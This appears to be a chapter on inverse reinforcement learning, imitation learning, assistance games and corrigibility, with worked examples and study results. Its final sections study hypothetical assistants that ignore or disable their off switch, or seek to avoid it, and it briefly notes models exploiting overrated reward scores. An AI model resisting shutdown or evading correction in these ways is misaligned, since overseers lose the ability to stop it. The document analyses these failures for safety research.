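Suppose a cloned driver makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, and after the first mistake gets every later step wrong. When mistakes are rare, the expected number of wrong steps in a trip of T steps is about εT²/2, because the first mistake spoils half the trip on average. With ε = 0.001, the driver gets on average about 4.9 steps wrong in a trip of 100 steps and 18.8 in a trip of 200. A driver who recovered immediately from each mistake would average only 0.1 and 0.2 wrong steps. Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023), in *Massively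 Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, cite a 2010 proof that the regret from cloning can grow with the square of the number of steps. DAgger reduces the problem by asking the expert what to do in the situations the learner gets into, but the expert must be available to answer.

Ho and Ermon (2016) argue in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that IRL avoids this build-up of errors because it compares whole paths instead of single decisions. A driver who knows that staying in the lane is good can work out how to return to it, but only with a model of the road or a chance to practise, neither of which cloning requires. Part of IRL's advantage may come from this extra information and not from the reward function.

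### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

The Pittsburgh taxi records, which researchers used to compare hard and soft Q-values, also show how inferred preferences compare with copied habits. The road network in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* has more than 300,000 road segments and 900,000 possible moves between them. The researchers described each route by 22 features, such as the distance on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. They assumed that drivers weigh these features the same way whatever their destination, so trips to different places could all help estimate one set of weights.

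On average, the soft model's predictions matched 78.8 per cent of the distance driven, compared with 72.4 per cent for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route. The soft model matched at least nine tenths of the distance on only 53 per cent of trips. Rawat and Rust therefore misdescribe the average when they say the model correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of paths.

In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) trained a richer model on 80 per cent of the trips, adding traffic reports, the time of day and a separate penalty for each road segment. They compared it with Markov models, a simple form of behavioural cloning. A Markov model predicts the choice drivers made most often at the same junction, given either the roads they had just used or the area they were heading for.

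| Method | Next turn correct | Route distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Markov model | 86.2% | 62.5% | 30.1% |
| Fastest route | – | 72.5% | 44.0% |
| Inferred costs | 93.2% | 82.6% | 61.0% |

The Markov model became less accurate when it used a more precise destination. It predicted 85.8 per cent of turns correctly when it ignored the destination, but 59.3 per cent when it divided the map into four million cells and used only past trips to the destination's cell, because it had seen few or no such trips. The model with inferred costs can use the exact destination without this problem, because a trip to the airport also provides evidence about how drivers will travel to the hospital.

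The extra information about traffic and time explains some of the lead but not most of it, since the inferred costs still predicted 91.0 per cent of turns without that information. However, the Markov models learned about each junction separately, whereas a modern neural network could clone the drivers' behaviour from road features and share what it learned between junctions. The comparison is therefore good evidence that inferring costs predicts turns better than looking up past habits, but weaker evidence that it predicts them better than cloning in general.

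Ziebart and colleagues also used the inferred costs to guess where a driver was going. This is inverse planning with a planner whose costs come from IRL. If the driver has gone from A to B, then

P(destination | route so far) ∝ P(destination) × W(B) / W(A),

where W(x) is the sum of exp(−cost) over all routes from x to that destination. Driving towards a place raises its W, and driving away lowers it. After a fifth of the trip, the model's guess was 5.8 kilometres from the true destination on average. An existing method that assumed drivers take efficient routes was 7.3 kilometres out, and the best Markov model 8.5. After four fifths of the trip, the first two methods were equally accurate, at about 4 kilometres. Knowing drivers' tastes in roads helped most when there was little of the route to go on.

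### Route planning in Google Maps

Barnes and colleagues applied the same idea worldwide, using 110 million trips for training, a road network with about 200 million states, and a reward function with 360 million parameters. A reward function suits this task because people can ask for a route to anywhere. A table of rewards needs one number for each turn, while a table of policies needs one for each combination of turn and destination, which could mean 200 million times as many. The rewards can also be calculated in advance, and an ordinary search program can then find the best route when someone asks for one.

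Barnes and colleagues compared the result with an existing system that predicted travel times and added hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. For driving worldwide, the share of recommended routes that exactly matched the route a person took rose from 42.8 to 49.6 per cent, a relative gain of about 16 per cent. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, tested in a smaller group of cities, it rose from 44.8 to 55.6 per cent, a relative gain of about 24 per cent. They report these as gains in "route quality", but the figures measure agreement with what people did, not whether people were happier with the routes. The trips also came from people using the app for navigation, some of whom may have just followed its directions.

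Most of the gain came from giving each road segment its own reward. In nine test cities, the existing system matched 42.7 per cent of driving routes. A maximum entropy model with a simple weighted sum of features matched 45.2 per cent, and one with a separate reward for each segment matched 49.2 per cent. The best model, which also included a neural network, matched 50.3 per cent. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that nobody ever closes, and the program compensated by giving the road a high reward. This improves the directions, but the reward reflects an error in the map rather than what drivers like about roads, so it would not help in another town.

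The learned rewards transferred well to new destinations, but accuracy fell when Barnes and colleagues used rewards learned in one region to predict routes in another. They interpret the fall as evidence of local preferences, though errors in local maps could also contribute. They didn't test a cloned policy, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse one would have done.

The choice of planner mattered much less. The best one used soft Q-values for the first ten steps and assumed perfect planning after that, as if people considered many routes for the next few junctions and only a rough plan beyond them. With the largest reward function, it matched 50.3 per cent of routes, compared with 50.1 for soft values throughout and 49.9 for the rule that Ramachandran and Amir used. Its main advantage was that it trained 70 per cent faster than the maximum entropy method.

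### Predicting the effects of a new policy

Changing a driver's destination doesn't change the roads, but economists often want to predict what people will do when the conditions they face change. For example, they might want to predict how people would respond to a change in Denmark's tax on new cars. That tax has hardly ever varied, so a policy fitted to buyers' past choices captures only how often people bought cars at the existing rate.

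Car prices do vary, and a krone of tax costs a buyer the same as any other krone of the price. Suppose 20 per cent of households replace their old car in a given year, and their choices among cheaper and dearer cars imply that 10,000 kroner is worth 0.2 units of reward to them. With β = 1, replacing the car is currently worth ln 4 ≈ 1.39 less than keeping it. If the tax falls by 50,000 kroner, replacing becomes worth 1 unit more, and the share who do so rises to 40 per cent. But cheaper new cars also lower the resale value of old ones. If the old car loses 20,000 kroner in value, the share rises only to 31 per cent, whereas the fitted policy would still predict 20 per cent.

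Because of such knock-on effects, the Danish study by Gillingham and colleagues (2022), which Rawat and Rust describe, modelled the whole market for new and used cars. For each possible tax, the economists calculated how people would buy, keep and trade cars once the market had settled. They found that Denmark could make most citizens better off, increase total revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions by lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on fuel. A policy fitted to people's behaviour could not show that most citizens would be better off, even if the tax had varied, because it contains no measure of welfare.

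Experiments can test predictions like these. Rawat and Rust cite two studies, from 2006 and 2026, in which researchers fitted a reward function to the control group of a field experiment and then accurately predicted how the treatment would change the behaviour of the treatment group. In the 2026 study, Lee and colleagues modelled readers of serial fiction, who could pay for the next episode or stop reading. Their model also predicted that publishers would earn more by charging for the most gripping episodes and giving away the weaker ones, because readers who would have paid for later episodes often stopped at a weak one.

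### Imitation by competition

To imitate someone, a machine must infer the person's reward function and act on it. The maximum entropy method solves a new planning problem each time it adjusts the reward function, which is too slow for a robot arm that can move in endless ways.

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, made the calculation practical. A neural network represents the reward function, so nobody has to choose the features by hand. The method then estimates the model's totals from sample movements instead of considering every possible one. These samples come from a policy that is only partly trained, so the method gives each of them a weight proportional to

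exp(total reward of the movement) / (probability that the policy produces it).

Suppose the policy makes two movements equally often, but the first has a reward that is higher by ln 3. Their weights are then 0.75 and 0.25, which match how often a softmax planner with β = 1 would make each movement. Rawat and Rust explain that the policy needs only a few rounds of training between changes to the reward function, because the weights correct for the policy being out of date.

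Ho and Ermon questioned whether imitation needs a reward function. Researchers often judge IRL methods by how well the resulting policy performs, so learning the policy directly might be simpler. Ho and Ermon proved that inferring a reward function by maximum causal entropy and then training a policy on it amounts to making the learner's occupancy measure resemble the demonstrator's. The occupancy measure is how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. If the reward function is unrestricted, the two measures match exactly.

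Their method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), does the matching with two neural networks. One is the learner's policy. The other, the discriminator, looks at a state and an action and estimates the probability D that they came from the demonstrator. Training repeats three steps:

1. The learner acts, and the program records its states and actions.
2. The discriminator trains to tell the learner's records from the demonstrator's.
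3. The policy trains by reinforcement learning, earning more for actions that the discriminator attributes to the demonstrator.

If the demonstrator brakes at a certain junction three times as often as the learner, the best possible discriminator assigns braking there D = 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. The learner then gets a higher reward for braking, so it brakes there more often. In Ho and Ermon's tests on simulated physical tasks, GAIL beat competing methods by a wide margin with various amounts of data. Because the learner practises, it experiences the consequences of its own mistakes, so GAIL avoids the main weakness of cloning without inferring what the demonstrator wants. This suggests that practice is what stops errors from building up, whether or not the learner has inferred a reward function.

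GAIL doesn't produce a reward function that can be used later, so *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) doesn't count it as fully a form of IRL. Once the learner behaves exactly like the demonstrator, the discriminator can't tell them apart, and D is 0.5 for everything. Before then, D depends on how often the demonstrator was in each state, which reflects the surroundings as well as what the demonstrator wanted.

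### A reward function for a different body

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the discriminator so that a usable reward function would remain at the end. Their method, AIRL, uses the same training loop, but its discriminator has the form

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)),

where π is the learner's current policy and f is a function to be learned. When the learner matches the demonstrator, D is 0.5, so exp(f) = π(a|s) and f = log π(a|s). This is the trivial reward function again, which treats a person as liking whatever they usually do. Fu and colleagues found that it led learners to mimic the demonstrator even after a change in the environment had made this pointless.

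They therefore split f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The second part, γh(s′) − h(s), has the form of potential shaping. For a softmax planner with β = 1 whose actions have certain results and whose reward r depends only on the state,

log π(a|s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s).

The two equations match if g is the reward and h is the value of each state. After training, the researchers discard h, which depends on the surroundings, and keep g.

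They tested whether g would transfer using a simulated four-legged robot called an ant. A program first learned from demonstrations by an ant with four working legs. Then the researchers disabled two legs, so the same movements had different results. According to Rawat and Rust, the ant trained with GAIL failed completely, while an ant trained on AIRL's reward function learned a new way to crawl. When nothing changed after the demonstrations, the two methods imitated about equally well.

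The second ant received the reward function but not the skill, so it had to practise again with its damaged body, using the reward function to measure its success. AIRL would therefore be of little use to a robot that had to work immediately after being damaged. The demonstrator was a program trained on a reward function that the researchers had written, so the test does not show how well AIRL handles people's mistakes.

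Fu and colleagues proved that g equals the true reward function, up to a constant, under these conditions:

- the true reward depends only on the state, and g does too;
- each action has only one possible result;
- the possible moves link the states closely enough to separate g from h.

The park example fails the first condition because the woman enjoys the left path itself. The traveller example fails the last because the traveller never has to choose between a daytime place and a night-time one. Fu and colleagues also proved that a learned reward function is guaranteed to transfer to every environment only if it depends on states alone. Later work, including *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), keeps this restriction.

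Rawat and Rust point out that economic choices rarely meet these conditions, because the pleasure or cost usually comes from the action itself, such as paying for an episode. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing "giving up the story" as their anchor action, which fixes the values in h and lets g depend on actions.

### Copying someone who makes mistakes

Cloning copies everything a demonstrator does, including mistakes, and GAIL is designed to do the same. Matching feature totals doesn't remove the mistakes either. Abbeel and Ng guarantee only that the learner will perform about as well as the expert, so if the expert is poor, the learner may be too.

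A learner that has inferred a person's reward function can outperform the person by planning more carefully. A clone of the traveller who took the flat road on 80 per cent of trips would take the hilly road on the rest, while a careful planner using his inferred reward function would always take the flat one. This is an improvement only if his trips over the hill were random errors, not if he had hidden reasons for them.

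Systematic mistakes are more dangerous, because they can become part of the inferred reward function. If drivers avoid a quick side street only because they don't know about it, a program that learns a separate reward for each road will assign that street a low one, as if the drivers disliked it. Better planning then makes the program avoid the street more reliably than the drivers did. Barnes and colleagues removed many noisy and poor routes from their data, but they still expected the program to learn some rewards that don't reflect what travellers want.

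Mistakes do less harm when they differ from one demonstration to the next. In 2008, Adam Coates, Abbeel and Ng used several flights by an expert pilot to teach a radio-controlled helicopter aerobatic manoeuvres such as loops and rolls. No single flight was exactly what the pilot intended, so their program treated each one as an imperfect version of the same intended path and estimated that path from all of them. The helicopter then followed the path more accurately than the pilot had. The program inferred only a path to follow, which is a narrower goal than a set of weights. It would also have copied any error the pilot repeated on every flight.

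### Rewards and imitation in recent work

Researchers increasingly combine imitation with rewards. Rawat and Rust describe a 2023 study of self-driving cars in which adding reinforcement learning to imitation reduced safety failures by 38 per cent. The researchers specified the reward themselves, so the study shows that having a reward function is useful but doesn't test whether inferring one is. A hand-written reward can also fail to reproduce human behaviour. In a 2021 racing study, programs rewarded for fast laps matched human speeds but controlled the car quite differently. Rawat and Rust also cite a 2024 study in which inferred rewards successfully guided self-driving cars in situations missing from the training data.

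They also warn that an inferred reward function can fail in the same way as a clone. If a program learns from city driving and confuses what drivers want with how city traffic behaves, its car may drive badly in the country. GLADIUS, a method from 2025, addresses a related weakness. Kang and colleagues, who developed it, showed that methods such as GAIL constrain Q-values only for the states and actions in the demonstrations, so Q-values elsewhere can be almost anything. GLADIUS estimates Q-values and the expected value of the next state with separate neural networks, then subtracts one from the other to get the reward. It can learn from old records without practice, but it still requires assuming the reward for one anchor action in each state.

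The choice between cloning and inferring rewards also arises in training language models. A model trained to predict the next word of human-written text is a behavioural clone, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next word. If the model makes a mistake early in an answer, it has to continue from text unlike the text it learned from, just as ALVINN had to steer from a position that no driver had shown it.

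To apply IRL here, developers would look for a reward function that scores answers written by people higher than the model's own, then train the model to raise its score. This is the GAIL loop with text in place of movements. More often, developers infer the reward function from people's preferences between pairs of answers. They usually assume that people choose by the softmax rule, with one reward for each whole answer. Both approaches score complete answers that the model generates during training, so it can learn to recover from its own mistakes.

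The ant's advantage matters less for a language model, because adding a word to a text always has the same result and there is no new body to adapt to. But the reward function still has to transfer to new questions and to answers unlike any that people wrote or compared. Its scores for such answers may be badly wrong, and a model trained hard enough to raise its score may find answers the reward function overrates. Learning from written answers also brings back the problem of the unskilled demonstrator. If people misspell a word more often than the model does, the misspelling is evidence that a person wrote the text, and a reward function that favours human writing will train the model to misspell it.

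## Using inferred goals to help people

The walker has taken one step east from the corner, and a helper at the café wonders whether to start making his coffee. If he is on his way there, an early start saves 3 units of waiting. If he isn't, the coffee goes to waste at a cost of 6. The helper gives the café a probability of 0.59, so starting now has an expected value of

0.59 × 3 − 0.41 × 6 ≈ −0.7,

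and the helper does nothing. After the second step east the probability is 0.74, the expected value is about +0.7, and the helper starts.

The café was the most likely destination both times, so someone who only wanted to predict where the walker was going would have given the same answer twice. A helper also has to consider how bad a mistake would be. Here, wasting a coffee is twice as bad as starting early is good, so the helper should start early only if the café's probability is above 2/3.

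### Waiting and asking

Starting after the second step is better than never starting, but waiting for a third step may be better still. The walker has a 0.61 probability of stepping east again, and that step would raise the probability that he is going to the café to 0.96 and make starting worth 2.6. If he turns north towards the park instead, the helper makes no coffee and loses nothing. If the coffee is just as useful a step later, waiting is therefore worth about 1.6, compared with 0.7 for starting now. The helper should start now only if the delay would cut the saving from 3 to less than about 1.4.

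The helper could also call out and ask him where he is going. If he answers honestly, the helper makes the coffee only when he wants it. The last column shows the most inconvenience the question could cause and still be worth asking, if the helper would otherwise have to decide immediately.

| Steps east | Probability of café | Value of starting now | Value with an honest answer | Value of the question |
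|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | −0.72 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 2.22 | 1.55 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 2.60 | 2.87 | 0.27 |

The question would be worth most, at 2, if the café's probability were exactly 2/3, where starting and not starting are equally good choices for the helper. By the third step, the answer would hardly ever change what the helper does. A helper who can wait also has less need to ask, because after two steps the question is worth only about 0.6 more than watching one more step.

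### Assistance games

In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2007) built assistants that make this kind of calculation over many steps. They tested them in two game-like tasks and in a program that helps people find folders on a computer, and reported that the assistants substantially reduced users' effort. In a longer article with the same title, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) treated the person's goal as a hidden part of the state. This makes the assistant's problem a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), like that of the hungry student who couldn't see the far parking spot. Asking a question is then an ordinary action that gives the assistant more information, as walking round the building did for the student.

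Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the person a second player who can adapt to the assistant. They described what researchers now usually call an assistance game, a shared task in which person and assistant have the same reward function but only the person knows it at the start. It runs as follows:

1. Chance picks a starting state and a set of reward parameters θ, from a prior that both players know. Only the person sees θ.
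2. At each step, both players see the state, choose actions and see what the other did.
3. Both receive the same reward, R(s, person's action, assistant's action; θ), and the state changes.

The players aim to maximise their total discounted reward. If the person wants coffee, the robot receives a reward when the person has coffee, not when the robot has it.

If the person follows a fixed policy, finding the assistant's best policy is again a POMDP, a result that later researchers credit to a 2020 paper by Shah and colleagues. But Fern and colleagues proved that choosing the best help is PSPACE-complete even when the outcome of every action is certain, so probably no method can do it efficiently in all cases.

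Finding the best pair of policies is harder. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a coordinator who instructs both players before the person learns θ. The coordinator's problem is a POMDP too, but each instruction must specify what the person should do under every possible θ. With four possible moves and 20 possible goals, there are 4²⁰ possible instructions, or about a trillion, at every step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential factor by using the fact that the person has full information. The method also works for people who choose imperfectly.

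### Acting to be understood

A person with an assistant has a reason to act differently than she would alone, because the assistant also learns about her goals from her actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. A woman values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. She can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The assistant initially treats all values of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. It watches what she makes, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

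Suppose θ is 0.49. If she were alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But an assistant that saw her do this would infer that she preferred staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own items, but the assistant makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her, which is a gain of 4.1.

More generally, making two staples leads to 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ) in total, and making one of each leads to 51 of each, worth 51 in total. Making one of each is therefore best when θ is between 41/92 ≈ 0.45 and, by symmetry, about 0.55. Someone acting alone would choose one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

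Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated people who guided a robot around a grid with several rewarding areas. The expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, which taught the robot little about the others. The teacher visited the other good areas as well. Over 500 random reward functions, the robot did better after the teacher's demonstrations than after the expert's, even though it used maximum entropy IRL, which assumes that demonstrators are not trying to teach. The robot learned best from the teacher when it assumed a moderate β. With β near 0 it learned nothing, and with a very high β too many reward functions predicted the same path.

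The simulated teacher succeeded because it knew how the robot would interpret its movements. Misunderstandings arise when the two have different expectations. Suppose the helper at the café knows that the walker, who never makes mistakes, is equally likely to want the café or the park. If he wants the café, he has to step east first. If he wants the park, east and north are equally good, but he will go north if he wants to be understood, since going east might suggest the café.

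He steps east. A literal helper, who assumes he is walking as if nobody were watching, gives the café a probability of 2/3. A pragmatic helper, who assumes he is trying to be understood, is certain that he wants the café. If he is trying to be understood, the literal helper may miss the chance to help, because at a probability of 2/3 starting the coffee is no better than not starting it. If he isn't, the pragmatic helper will waste one coffee in three, which cancels out what the other two save.

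Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show that a literal assistant can leave a person with no way to get what she wants. In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes and have each placed a block. Shape A needs two more blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The person places the next block and the robot places the last.

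Suppose the person wants A, but the robot's prior probability for A is 0.2. She puts her block at the side. Someone building A would always do this and someone building B would do it half the time, so a literal robot raises the probability of A only to 1/3. B is still more likely, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes B. Putting her own block on top would have been no better, since A has no block there. The robot makes the same mistake whenever its prior for A is below 1/3, however high β is.

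Lazarski and Fisac's pragmatic robot reasons through four stages:

1. A person working alone chooses by the softmax rule.
2. A literal robot interprets her actions on that assumption.
3. A person who foresees the literal robot's response chooses the action that will lead to the best result.
4. The pragmatic robot assumes that it is working with the person in stage 3.

A person who wants B now puts her block on top, so a block at the side means she wants A. The pragmatic robot therefore becomes certain of her goal after one action, whatever its prior. Lazarski and Fisac prove that this one round of reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies if each goal has its own signal and the person loses nothing by signalling. They call such games action-separable.

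The proof assumes that the person acts on even the slightest advantage. When the prior for A is below 1/3, the person in stage 3 has only one reason to signal, which is that the literal robot she imagines sometimes departs from its best guess. The more reliable she thinks that robot is, the weaker this reason becomes.

Lazarski and Fisac argue that a pragmatic robot responds better to people even if its model of them is wrong. Their own example also shows what this responsiveness can cost. If 20 per cent of people want A and the robot knows it, the two robots build the wrong shape this often:

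| Robot | People act as if alone | People try to be understood |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 20% | 20% |
| Pragmatic | 40% | 0% |

The pragmatic robot fails everyone who wants B and happens to put a block at the side. Lazarski and Fisac tested their method only on this task, with no human participants, so nobody knows which column is closer to how people would behave.

### Combining words with actions

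People usually tell a helper what they want, but seldom completely. Suppose the walker takes one step east and calls out, "Can you get the door?" The café and the library have doors, but the park doesn't. If he is equally likely to say this on his way to either building, a helper who used only his words would give each building a probability of 0.5. A helper who used only the step would give the café 0.59, and one who used both would give it 0.88.

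Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built an assistant called CLIPS that combines the two kinds of evidence. It works in four steps:

1. For each possible goal, it works out a joint plan for the person and the assistant, with softmax errors.
2. It picks out the coming actions that the person might mention, such as handing over a key, and forms possible commands from them.
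3. A language model estimates how probable the person's words are for each command.
4. The program multiplies the goal's prior by the probabilities of the person's actions and words.

CLIPS leaves its own actions out of the last step. If it included them, it might infer from its inactivity that the person wanted something that required no help.

The assistant then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, averaged over the possible goals. When someone asks it to unlock a red door and there are two red doors, it picks the one that leads to both gems she might want. When someone sets out three plates and asks for forks and knives, it has to infer that she wants three of each.

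The researchers tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles in which the person wants one of four gems, and on 25 simulated household tasks. The table shows the average probability each method assigned to the true goal.

| Method | Gems | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | – |
| People | 0.67 | – |

In the gem puzzles, the other planning assistants took between 1.26 and 1.68 times as many steps as CLIPS to reach the person's goal. CLIPS's judgments also correlated with those of 100 human participants, at 0.93 for which gems the person wanted and 0.96 for how to help. This fits an earlier experiment in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023), where 120 people watched a person and a robot working together. Participants who could read the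 person's instructions worked out the team's goal faster and with less uncertainty.

These comparisons favour CLIPS in two ways. The researchers wrote puzzles with ambiguous instructions, where combining the evidence should help most, and they measured its speed with a simulated person who followed the kind of joint plan that CLIPS assumes. CLIPS also evaluates every goal on a fixed list, so it cannot propose new ones, unlike the language-model systems described earlier. It cannot ask questions either. It chooses each action as if the goal will be certain by the next step, so it would assign no value to an action whose only purpose was to find out the goal.

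### A building partner in Minecraft

CLIPS had at most a dozen goals to consider. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant for a task with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The task uses a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. Only the person sees a plan of the house to build. Each correct block adds 1 to their shared reward and each incorrect one subtracts 1.

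An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method built almost nothing. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to leave building to the person. The researchers could encourage it to build slightly more by rewarding it only for its own correct blocks. They warn that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the person from building in order to do the work itself.

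AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network uses everything that has happened so far to predict which type of block belongs in each place and what the person will do next. A search program then uses these predictions to compare possible sequences of actions, much as a chess program compares moves. The network can handle so many possible goals because it makes predictions for each place instead of listing whole houses.

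Laidlaw and colleagues first paired the assistant with a simulated person trained to imitate human players. With the assistant's help, this person placed or broke 158 blocks per house instead of 200. The assistant built 27 per cent of the house, and together they finished 80 per cent of it, compared with 71 per cent for the simulated person alone. The best version of the standard method reduced the number of blocks the person placed or broke only to 191.

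The assistant's model of the person strongly affected how much it helped. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated people, including one trained to choose roughly as the softmax rule describes. That one built much faster than real people and predicted their actions very badly. Assistants trained with the two purely reward-seeking models were the least helpful. The researchers chose a model that combines planning with imitation, which predicted people's actions fairly well and built at about their speed. With this model, the assistant reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179 and built 26 per cent of the house.

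Sixteen people then built houses alone and with three different assistants. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for a human expert and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate human helpers. The imitator had only nine recorded sessions of human help to learn from, so the study doesn't show how good a well-trained one could be. Participants particularly liked how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and someone broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

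Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way. The usual training on people's preferences can encourage a model to mislead them. In an assistance game, a simulated user would have a task that the model couldn't see, and a separate judge would check at the end whether the model had completed it. The model would then have a reason to ask about unclear requests and less to gain from a convincing wrong answer. The researchers describe this as future work and haven't tested it.

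### Learning to work together

AssistanceZero is not guaranteed to be close to the best possible assistant. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, prove such a guarantee for a simpler game. In each of T rounds, the person sees what she currently wants and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. What she wants can change from round to round. At first, neither player knows what the other's actions will mean.

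The best pair of policies is hard to find because there are so many pairs. With ten things the person might want and five actions for each player, there are 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that two efficient learning algorithms, one for each player, can earn close to 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best pair's total reward. Over T rounds, the total shortfall below that level grows no faster than about T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the players agree on a code beforehand, the total shortfall grows only about as fast as √T. They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a higher fraction unless a widely believed conjecture about the limits of computation is false.

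The guarantee requires the person to follow one of the algorithms, and the assistant to find out after every round how well it did. Someone with a new assistant might not follow any of these algorithms or give the assistant that feedback.

### Why an uncertain assistant accepts correction

An assistant with a fixed goal, such as fetching coffee, has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, even if staying on isn't one of its goals, because it can't fetch the coffee while it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argue that an assistant that is unsure of the person's goal can have a reason to leave the off switch alone.

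In the off-switch game, a robot is considering an action whose value to a person is U. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once without letting her intervene, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce its plan and wait for her to let it continue or switch it off. A rational person lets it continue only if U is positive, so waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0). This is never less than the larger of 0 and the average of U, which is the most the robot can get by deciding for itself. If U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better.

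At the café, U is 3 if the walker wants coffee and −6 if he doesn't. After his second step, starting the coffee is worth 0.67, while offering to start it, and stopping if he shakes his head, is worth 2.22. Asking him where he is going gives the same figures, because the robot learns as much from his use of this off switch as from an honest answer. The benefit depends on the person having a reason for using the switch. If the switch went off at random, waiting for it would be worth something between the average of U and 0, and the robot would do at least as well by deciding for itself.

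People also press switches by mistake. Suppose the walker gives the wrong signal 10 per cent of the time, shaking his head when he wants coffee or nodding when he doesn't. After two steps, offering first is still worth more than starting without asking (1.85 compared with 0.67). But once the helper is more than about 95 per cent sure that he wants coffee, it does better by ignoring his signal.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues work out the general trade-off for a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Let π be the probability that the person lets the robot continue, and suppose that she follows the softmax rule. Then the robot's incentive to wait is

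σ²β × average of π(1 − π) − |μ| × P(she overrules its best guess).

The first term is the benefit of learning from her choice. The second is the loss the robot would expect if her choice had nothing to do with U. As the robot becomes more certain, σ² shrinks to zero and only the second term remains.

### When the assistant is sure of itself

A critic can therefore object that the robot accepts correction only while it is unsure what the person wants. As it learns more about her goals, it has less reason to accept correction, and it may stop doing so just when it has become capable enough to do serious harm.

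Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reply that deferring is sometimes a mistake. A self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery school shouldn't offer the child an off switch, because it is clear where the car should go and the child can't judge how well it is driving. They also point out that a robot may know someone's goals exactly but lack facts that she has. A helper who knows how much the woman wants to post her letter may not know that she gave it to a friend this morning.

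Designers could keep the robot deferential by making it less certain than its evidence justifies, but it would then be less useful because it would keep stopping for approval it didn't need. The more actions it had to choose from, the more value it would lose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that the robot's uncertainty should be accurate. They also acknowledge that their argument assumes the off switch is the robot's only source of information about U. If there were another source, the robot might disable the switch, learn about U from that source, and then decide for itself.

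An accurate level of uncertainty is hard to achieve, since even a small error in the assumed planner can reverse an adviser's recommendation. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) describes an assistant that ignores its off switch because of a programming error. The assistant can do a safe job worth 1 or a risky job worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky job is therefore worth either 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. In one assistant out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. This assistant values the risky job at 2 or 54, so it always prefers the risky job to the safe one.

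If θ is 1, the person tells the assistant to do the safe job, but it does the risky one. She tells it to shut down, and it carries on. The assistant is still uncertain about θ and learns from her instructions, but none of the possibilities it considers gives it a reason to stop. The average result is about −1 even when we include the nine assistants in ten that work properly and she gives the best possible instructions. The off-switch theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes the robot's probabilities are correct.

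One reply is to have the assistant check its own model. Carey describes a 2017 proposal by Milli and colleagues in which the assistant obeys every instruction for a trial period, then compares what the person did with what it would have predicted. If its predictions were poor, it defers to the person from then on. This would catch many errors, but not all. Suppose the assistant's software confuses a good action with a bad one and always performs the bad one. Each time the person chooses the good action, the assistant records a correct prediction, so it passes the check and then continues to perform the bad action indefinitely.

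Requiring the assistant to obey the switch helps more. If the assistant in Carey's example must stop when told to, the person can ask for the safe job and shut the assistant down if it starts the risky one, which gives an average result of 0.9. But an assistant that expects to be stopped may look for a way to do the risky job without entering a state where the switch works. Giving it a large reward for shutting down would make it shut down even when nothing was wrong. Giving it exactly the reward it would have received by carrying on works if avoiding the switch slightly lowers its total reward, but fails if avoiding the switch slightly raises it.

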